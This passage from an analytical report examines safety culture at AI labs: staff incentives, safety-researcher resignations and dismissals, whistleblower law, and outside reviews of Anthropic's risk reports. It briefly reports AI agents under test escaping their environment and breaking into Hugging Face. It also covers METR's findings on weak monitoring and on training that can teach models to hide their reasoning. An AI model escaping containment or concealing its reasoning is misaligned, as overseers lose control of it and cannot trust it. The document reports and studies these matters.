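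Personnel costs normally include shares and payroll taxes, so "wages" is probably the wrong word for all of this. The misuse-prevention jobs that Axios found pay in the mid to upper $200,000s a year, less than a quarter of the average cost per employee. A few very large pay packages may raise the average, but shares probably account for much of the gap. At OpenAI, a researcher on biological and chemical risks can earn a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000.

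Safety work at these labs is therefore very well paid. Modest pay helped screen applicants for their motives in the Zambian trial, but these labs have to assess motives in some other way.

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced.

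The question about the stock asks about accepting a loss for the sake of safety, which is closer to what safety culture needs than general enthusiasm for the mission. But a candidate loses nothing by giving the right answer. One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. Future applicants can read that post, and some already pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews.

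Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants would accept such a loss, and that 27 of them pass the interview. If 21 of the other 70 also pass, 56 percent of those who pass are sincere. If coaching raises that 21 to 42, the figure drops to 39 percent. The interview still improves on the original 30 percent, but by 9 percentage points instead of 26. The question about a past dilemma may hold up better against coaching, because applicants who invent a story must also answer follow-up questions about it.

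Anthropic does not negotiate pay, so it learns nothing from how hard an applicant bargains. Mills reports, citing a single unnamed source, that chief executive Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Two former employees said the stock question was not always part of the hiring process, while posts on Blind suggest that Anthropic was asking it in 2025. If the company added the question as its shares became more valuable, its managers were presumably worried about the sorting that economic theory predicts.

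Once people are hired, their shares may undermine the purpose of the interview question. Wilmers and colleagues recommend that employers share ownership with staff to cushion them against AI's effects on jobs, and note that stock gives employees "a strong interest in the company's success". This is a sensible way to spread the gains, but it also means that an employee who tells an interviewer the stock could go to zero will soon have a great deal to lose if it does.

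### Backgrounds, promotions and votes

Outsiders can sometimes trace where new staff come from. *OpenAI and Anthropic Shift Focus to Sales by Hiring Salesforce Talent* (Miller, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the two labs had hired more than 85 people that year from Salesforce, a business software company, with over 45 going to Anthropic. Many had connections at large corporations. Forty-five people are less than 1 percent of Anthropic's staff. Their seniority would matter more than their number, because a sales chief who helps decide launch dates has far more influence than 40 account managers.

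Well-known researchers have moved too, including Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 after criticizing OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Fortune (2025) suggests that Anthropic's commitment to safety attracted some top engineers, but also mentions flexible work and the popularity of the company's models. A few prominent moves don't show which of these factors mattered to other staff.

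Larger counts of people's backgrounds are unreliable. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, its current careers page, states that about half of its technical staff have doctorates and about half had no earlier experience of machine learning. In a count of 1,680 engineers' résumés on the developer site besthub.dev, only 13.7 percent, or about 230 people, had doctorates. Anthropic has roughly 3,000 technical staff if 56 percent of its employees are technical, so nearly all of the 1,300 or so outside the résumé count would need doctorates to bring the total to half. The résumé count may have missed many degrees, or the careers page may be out of date. Public evidence this uncertain about degrees can hardly establish what staff believe about risk.

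Promotions are even harder to observe. In the résumé count, 80 percent of Anthropic's engineers had the same job title regardless of seniority, so an outsider cannot tell who has been promoted. This is a serious gap because a lab could hire cautious people for years but promote the ones who ship fastest, without any change to its careers page.

Staff also have a small formal role in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares carry no right to profits and give their holders a vote only on certain matters. If every employee had an equal vote and Kedrosky's estimate is right, people who joined within the past nine months would cast about half of those votes.

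## Resignations, dismissals and staff testimony at AI labs

Outsiders can't see whom an AI lab promotes, but they often hear when a researcher leaves. Some departing staff publish their reasons, and these essays and posts are the closest thing to inside testimony. They are a skewed sample, because engineers who are satisfied with a launch have little reason to say so publicly.

### From Anthropic's founding to the letter for Altman

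Anthropic began when Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they were worried OpenAI was scaling up its technology rapidly without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic's founders have since become very rich, but they could hardly have counted on that in 2021. Their exit also gave OpenAI a rival, and staff who left in later years complained about the race between the two.

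On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. The signers complained that the board had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". Altman returned within the week, and three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats.

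More than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter, so a signature is very little evidence of any one signer's motives. Employees had a financial reason to put the company ahead of its mission, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. But they also had reason to sign if they admired Altman, thought the board owed them an explanation, or didn't want to be among the few who refused. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed.

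The letter is better evidence about who held power at OpenAI. The nonprofit board had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not sustain the dismissal when staff were ready to leave.

### The safety departures of 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported. Both had worked on safety. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had told him he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

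Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned the following month. They had led the superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its main priorities. Lawfare notes that OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing power to the team, but Leike said his researchers had been struggling to get enough. The team dissolved almost immediately after the two left.

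Lawfare concludes that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That is a lot to infer from two resignations and a reorganization. A record of the computing power the team received would be stronger evidence, because it would show whether OpenAI kept its promise.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by late August. He said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and described people individually giving up. He said he could not speak to everyone's reasons and acknowledged that some of those who remained had moved to similar work on other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risks was crucial.

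In October Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years, and the company disbanded his team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he thought neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI. That article and Meyer's (2024) *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* also report that he wanted to be independent and publish more freely. Someone can have both reasons for leaving, and a researcher who mainly wants to publish might leave even a very careful lab.

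### How shares keep people quiet

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade anyone who signed it to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, expecting to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the equity clause. Within about a week, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

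The agreements make the earlier record hard to interpret, because people who left quietly before May 2024 may have been content or may have been paid to stay silent. William Saunders, a superalignment researcher, would not say why he had left that February. By August, he and Kokotajlo were publicly criticizing OpenAI's arguments against a California safety bill. The agreement may or may not explain why he waited to speak out.

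Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, though more narrowly. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained them. He said Anthropic was removing the language and would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Unvested shares, which employees forfeit if they leave too early, give current staff a financial reason not to object. Suppose an engineer has $4 million in unvested shares and thinks that opposing a launch carries a 2 percent risk of dismissal. The expected cost of speaking up is $80,000. If the share price triples, that cost rises to $240,000. A lab's commercial success can therefore keep staff quiet even when their concerns and the risks of a launch haven't changed.

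Unsold shares give employees a reason to stay, but those who have made enough money from selling shares can afford to lose their jobs. Staff at a private company usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, so OpenAI's expected public offering gives critics on its staff a reason to stay until then. If many people resign afterward, some will be long-standing critics who can finally afford to leave and others will be happy employees who can afford to retire, so a count of departures would not distinguish between the two groups.

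### OpenAI's teams and leaders in 2026

In the second week of February 2026, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in a New York Times essay about the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig doubted that the promise would last, because the business model "creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026). Few other departing staff have blamed commercialization so directly. Her prediction is also more useful than a general warning because outsiders can check it.

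In the same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation the executive called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Outsiders cannot tell from these reports which account is right.

OpenAI had also just closed its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the closure and disclosed that the author's boyfriend works at Anthropic. The team had only seven people, who all moved to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and left the company in July.

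That summer, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, points out that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over from him on an interim basis.

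The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said in an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, so they mainly disagree about whether to call it disbanding the team.

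There is a decent case for spreading safety work across teams, because a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored, and specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The risk is that nobody has an overall view of the dangers, and that people who judge a model now answer to managers who want to release it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory favors keeping work that is hard to measure in a separate job with weak incentives. But OpenAI slowed its next model in August, after the reorganization, because of the model's hacking ability, so it was still able to hold back.

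Commercial leaders were leaving at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* names seven recent departures. Four had worked on safety, ethics or the mission: Heidecke, Achiam, ethics head Chloé Bakalar and former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal. The other three, Fidji Simo, Brad Lightcap and Denise Dresser, had run large parts of the business. Simo cited her health, and one unnamed source called the departures a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. Axios attributes none of the seven exits to a dispute over safety.

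These facts fit a general clear-out before a share offering about as well as they fit an exodus of worried safety staff. Four in seven is still a high proportion, because safety and ethics leaders are a small minority of any company's executives, though reporters may be more likely to notice their departures.

### The October dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. About two months later, it fired three safety researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives their accounts.

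| Researcher | Safety work | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | Helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in | Talking too much to outside safety organizations |
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation | The way he communicated with METR, without details |
| Jasmine Wang | Coined "pacing" as a term for slowing AI development deliberately | Accessing an executive's email |

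Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property and believes OpenAI fired him on a pretext. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Wang says she once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterward. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three warned that the firings were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. They also asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators.

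OpenAI told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had each broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

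Both sides could be partly right, because an employer can discover a real breach of policy and still choose which breaches to punish. Wang doesn't dispute having had access to the inbox, but it's unclear whether OpenAI would have fired a salesperson for the same thing. To find out, an investigator would need to know how the company treated employees who broke the same rules but had never worked with outside safety groups.

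OpenAI has not published the details that would allow such a comparison. It may have good reasons, since describing a leak can disclose the information again. Achiam, by then a former employee, did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he argued that the kind of information they had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out more broadly that the labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

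The effect on safety culture depends on why the remaining staff believe the dismissals happened, whatever the true reason was. An employee who doesn't know exactly what OpenAI dismissed three colleagues for may avoid anything that resembles it, including the routine conversations with evaluators that the company says it wants. If the company's version is correct, a clear written account of the violations, even one only staff could read, would limit this damage.

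### David Robinson's essay

On October 3, the day after the firings became public, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had quit OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

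Robinson argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that this method no longer worked for such capable systems. He wanted AI labs to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

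Robinson praised his colleagues. If he is right, OpenAI's problem is that constant launches leave conscientious people too little time, and hiring more of them would not fix it. His account therefore supports the explanation based on incentives and daily practice more than the one based on dilution. Robinson knew the safety reports as well as anyone, but one person's view of a company with thousands of employees can still be wrong, and he presumably saw less of teams that had little to do with launches.

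Some skeptical online commenters proposed that anyone who quits an AI lab for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The suggestion is sensible, although a person's wealth does not make their argument false. Disclosure would distinguish people who gave up millions by leaving from those who had already sold their shares. Public criticism may also reduce the value of any large stake a former employee still holds.

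On October 31, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 20 House Democrats had asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic largely escaped public criticism from its own researchers until 2026. On February 9 of that year, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of its Safeguards Research team with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He came closest when he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The remark could describe a serious compromise at Anthropic or an ordinary difficulty of working life, and he named no decision that anyone could check.

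Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said OpenAI staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

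Coxon's comparison is valuable because few people have worked at both labs and described them publicly. By his account, Anthropic has kept a workforce that takes the risks seriously, but competition still drives what the lab does. If he is right, a lab's staff can be concerned about the risks without the lab acting cautiously, and retaining mission-motivated staff is not enough to prevent drift.

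After a researcher resigned from Anthropic, two senior researchers who stayed publicly backed parts of what he had written. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said more senior employees tended to be more worried and attributed continued development to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

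Anthropic employees can write this under their own names and keep their jobs, which is a good sign for the company's safety culture. But the sign is limited, because warning about the dangers of AI is part of Anthropic's public identity, and its share prospectus mentions existential risk. Hubinger and Marks were discussing AI in general. An employee who publicly opposed the release of a particular model in the week of its launch would test the company's tolerance for dissent much more.

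Fewer Google DeepMind staff have publicly resigned over safety, but that is weak evidence that staff are satisfied. Nolan reported in 2025 that the company was enforcing noncompete clauses that kept some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months while it continued to pay them. This gives those researchers a reason to stay, and a reason to avoid a fight with the company if they leave. In the best-known departure from Google's AI research, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, but said that Google had acted very responsibly. At 75, he also felt too old for detailed technical work.

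At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, two co-founders announced within two days of each other in February 2026 that they were leaving. Tech Brew reports that half of the founding members had left by then. Both men posted friendly farewells, and one looked forward to the "most consequential" year for humanity. The high rate of departures may only mean that founders of AI companies have many other opportunities, not that xAI has safety problems. The same may be true when senior people leave OpenAI.

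People can give conflicting explanations for the same departure. In January 2026 Barret Zoph returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, a start-up he had co-founded with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", while OpenAI's Simo told hers that Murati had fired him after he said he was thinking of leaving, according to Fortune (2026). Safety does not seem to have been an issue for either side.

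### Retention rates and moves between labs

The most widely reported retention figures come from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. According to Nolan's summary, Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

These figures do not correspond to legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI are both hybrids but differ by 13 points, while DeepMind, an ordinary subsidiary, is within two points of Anthropic. DeepMind's paid noncompetes may explain part of its score. OpenAI has also tried to retain staff, reportedly offering some researchers more than $2 million in bonuses and $20 million in extra equity to keep them from joining Sutskever's new company.

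Rapid hiring can also inflate a lab's retention rate. If two labs each lose a third of their recruits per year, a lab whose recruits arrived a year ago on average will have kept about 67 percent of them, and one whose recruits arrived six months ago on average will have kept about 82 percent. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could arise even if staff at both were equally happy. The published percentages don't show whether Anthropic's hires were that much newer.

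SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to one. Engineers had several reasons besides safety for choosing Anthropic, including the freedom it gives researchers. Some people have left Anthropic for its competitors, including the safety specialist Dylan Scandinaro, who left in February 2026 to run OpenAI's Preparedness team.

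### Testing what departures reveal

A list of safety researchers who left does not show whether they left at a higher rate than other staff. Kokotajlo's estimate that about 14 of OpenAI's 30 safety researchers had left by late August 2024 allows a rough comparison. If OpenAI was losing a third of its other staff each year, ordinary turnover would have removed about seven of the 30 in eight months. If SignalFire's 67 percent is instead the share of staff who remain two full years after joining, the expected number is about four.

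By this calculation, AGI safety staff left at between two and three and a half times the normal rate. That is the best evidence of selective exit at any of the labs, but it isn't very strong. The figure for safety departures comes from one critic's memory. The normal turnover rate comes from an investor's report that covers a different period, and recent hires may quit more often than veterans. Some members of the superalignment team may also have left because the jobs they had taken no longer existed after the team lost its leaders and closed.

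OpenAI's hiring also reduced the group's share of its staff. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023 and, by press counts, about 1,700 the following September. If all 30 had stayed and OpenAI had hired nobody else for the same work, the group would still have fallen from about 4 percent of staff to less than 2 percent. The departures, which journalists covered extensively, roughly halved that share again, so hiring and departures reduced it by about the same proportion.

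Growth also makes public resignations more frequent. If a tenth of a lab's staff leave each year and one leaver in 100 publishes a protest, a lab with 500 employees will produce one protest every two years, and a lab with 5,300 will produce about five a year. A reader who judged the lab by the number of protests would think conditions had become ten times worse, even if staff were as content as before.

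People who leave a lab can take their concerns elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI lost a prominent critic of its priorities to a competitor when Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made the same move that August and left for Murati's start-up within months. Brundage instead went to work outside the labs, where he could speak more freely but could no longer argue against a launch from inside.

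Moves between rivals can still change how safely the industry behaves. Suppose two equally large labs each have 20 percent of staff who would accept a costly delay to fix a risk, and that acting on a warning takes two such people. At each lab, 4 percent of random pairs could act. If all of these employees gather at one lab, its share rises to 40 percent and 16 percent of its pairs could act, while none of the other lab's pairs could. The industry average doubles to 8 percent. This is an improvement if one very careful lab can set the standard for everyone, but a serious loss if a single careless lab is enough to cause a catastrophe.

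People who left the labs also disagree about what is wrong. Robinson blamed the pace of launches, Hitzig the incentives of advertising, and Leike a shortage of computing power and attention. Coxon blamed a lack of seriousness at one lab and a race at the other. Kokotajlo described something closer to socialization, saying that the majority and "the incentives that the people are under" shape staff opinion about what is reasonable. Each of them saw a different part of a company in a different year, so these explanations may all be true. None of them mainly blames the salespeople and account managers who, according to headcounts, have joined the labs.

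Testimony from people who stay would help balance the record. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of several leading labs signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. The signers gave up less than people who resign, and they are a small part of the total workforce, but having already found a better job cannot explain why they spoke out.

### What California law protects

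California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff at the largest AI developers when they report dangers. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting, or use a contract or policy to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors about reports at least quarterly.

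The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. Employees must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

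The researchers whom OpenAI fired in October probably held jobs that qualify for protection, but the protection does not cover disclosures to METR, journalists or the public. Balesni and Korbak would have a stronger claim if they had also warned their managers about a catastrophic danger. They would then have to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. If they succeeded, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in a civil case, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons.

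The law gives less protection to an engineer who discovers, two days before a release, that a safety test ran with the wrong settings. SB 53's whistleblower rules do not cover an engineer who works on the product and has no responsibility for safety incidents. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a manager or the government, but it may not cover this engineer's report because running a careless test is not necessarily illegal.

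## What this predicts for safety culture at AI labs, and what the record shows

The law protects only some of the people who might object to a risky launch, so a lot depends on whether a lab's own habits encourage staff to speak up and managers to listen. Hospitals, microfinance lenders and social enterprises give some idea of what happens to such habits when money starts to matter more. But AI labs are unusual employers in ways that make drift more likely in some respects and less likely in others.

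### How far the comparison with other sectors holds

Employee ownership makes mission drift more likely at AI labs than it was in hospitals, because the people who might object to a hasty launch own part of the company. The exception is the few employees who have already sold enough shares to stop worrying about their jobs. When a private equity firm cuts staff at a nursing home, by contrast, the savings go to the firm and its investors, not to the nursing assistants who might have objected.

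Scarce skills mostly have the opposite effect, because a lab has to care what its hardest-to-replace staff think. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring.

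Employees' bargaining power helps safety only if they use it for that purpose. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used theirs to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. Job candidates can reward a lab only for the safety practices they have heard about.

Many people at the labs believe that good safety research requires the most powerful models, which a lab can afford only if it sells a lot. Amodei argues that a leading company can also do more to pull its rivals toward better practices, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Hospital managers, by contrast, can argue that profitable surgery pays for the emergency room, but few would claim that the surgery itself makes emergency care safer.

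The belief may be correct, but it makes drift more likely because it gives the most committed employees a reason to accept haste. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to do safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month.

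The worst harms from AI would fall mainly on outsiders and might be very rare, which also makes drift more likely. Researchers could detect seven extra deaths per 10,000 emergency visits because they had records of millions of visits. If a lab's carelessness doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, its chance of getting through ten years without one falls only from 99 to 98 percent, so its record will almost certainly look as good as a careful lab's. Stelling and colleagues note that other dangerous industries learned safety gradually from accidents, which is a poor method when a single accident could be irreversible. The break-ins by AI models under test in 2026 did give the labs some warning, with fairly little harm.

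Customers sometimes pay for safety work, which counteracts mission drift, but mainly when it makes the product more reliable for them. They have little reason to pay a lab to protect strangers from weapons that other people build with its models. A commercial lab could therefore improve the safety work its customers pay for while neglecting the rest, much as converted hospitals cut psychiatric beds without giving heart patients worse care.

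### Four predictions that could fail

The theory and the evidence from other sectors lead to predictions that are specific enough to be wrong.

| Prediction | Reason to expect it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions that nobody measures weaken before measured ones | Rewards pull effort toward whatever managers count | Published testing gets worse while unrecorded care holds up |
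| Safety staff lose authority before they lose numbers | New hospital owners changed instructions faster than they changed staff | Safety teams shrink but can still stop a launch |
| Hybrids come to behave like ordinary commercial rivals | Nonprofit hospitals often respond to the market as for-profit ones do | The gap between hybrid and ordinary labs stays the same or widens |
| Early hiring and training slow the change | Habits that people learn at their first employer can last for years | Labs with a strong early emphasis on safety retreat as fast as the rest |

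A "weaker" safety culture is hard to define because the models keep getting more powerful. A lab that tests as carefully as it did a year ago may be taking a bigger risk, since a mistake could now do more damage.

### Promises, paperwork and grades

The broadest comparison of the labs is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026.

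The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached agreed danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. But the same four companies and xAI published fuller safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

This is roughly what the prediction about unmeasured precautions implies. A regulator can easily check that a framework exists, but nobody can test a promise to pause until a dangerous model arrives. This evidence has a weakness, though. The pledges were public and outsiders noticed when the labs changed them, whereas the prediction is about precautions that no index records, such as how many odd test results an engineer follows up.

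The frameworks also leave labs a lot of room to become less careful without breaking a rule. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

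Risk culture is one of six parts of the governance score, which had a median of 20 percent. A company can score well on this part by describing good habits, even if its staff don't have them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a lab's documented commitments may not match its practice.

The table compares the latest grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to show the short-term trend. Each cell shows the December 2025 grade followed by the July 2026 grade.

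| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ to C+ | C+ to C | C to C |
| Risk assessment | B to C+ | B to C+ | C+ to C+ |
| Current harms | C+ to B- | C- to C | C to C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ to B- | C+ to C+ | C+ to C |
| Existential safety | D to D+ | D to D+ | D to D |
| Governance and accountability | B- to B | C+ to C | C- to C- |
| Information sharing | A- to B+ | B to B- | C to B- |

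Grades for risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities, fell two steps at both hybrids. This fits the prediction poorly, because such tests are among the easiest precautions to count. The experts may have expected more of stronger models, and the December edition used 35 indicators rather than 37. OpenAI's overall drop is also smaller than it looks, since its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

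### What outside reviewers found

Reviewers with access to a lab's internal documents can learn more about the precautions that nobody counts. In May 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training methods, and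 they were not confident that Anthropic would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

The finding matters for the study of drift because models' limited capability protects against harm, and a commercial lab works to make its models more capable. If the lab's other precautions don't improve, the risk rises.

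The August report also disclosed some lapses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. These are good examples of precautions that lapse when nobody tracks them. They do not show that Anthropic was more careful two years earlier, when it ran far fewer agents and published less about its failures. A lab that discloses mistakes it could have hidden also has at least part of a good safety culture.

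The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it asked for no redactions. METR had much more access for its November assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

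More access for evaluators did not mean that the public learned more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern but also a commercial one. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as charity donors have to trust people they cannot monitor.

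OpenAI has also started to let evaluators in. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors. The rules cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Conversations with employees could reveal more about safety culture than any index, provided they believe they can talk freely. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers six weeks before publication, partly over their dealings with outside groups, which will make some employees doubt that they can.

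### Who can stop a launch

Safety staff also lose authority when a lab drops or weakens a pledge to pause, even if the lab doubles their number. Without a written rule to point to, a safety researcher has to persuade an executive who wants to launch, rather than just show that the model has crossed the rule's threshold.

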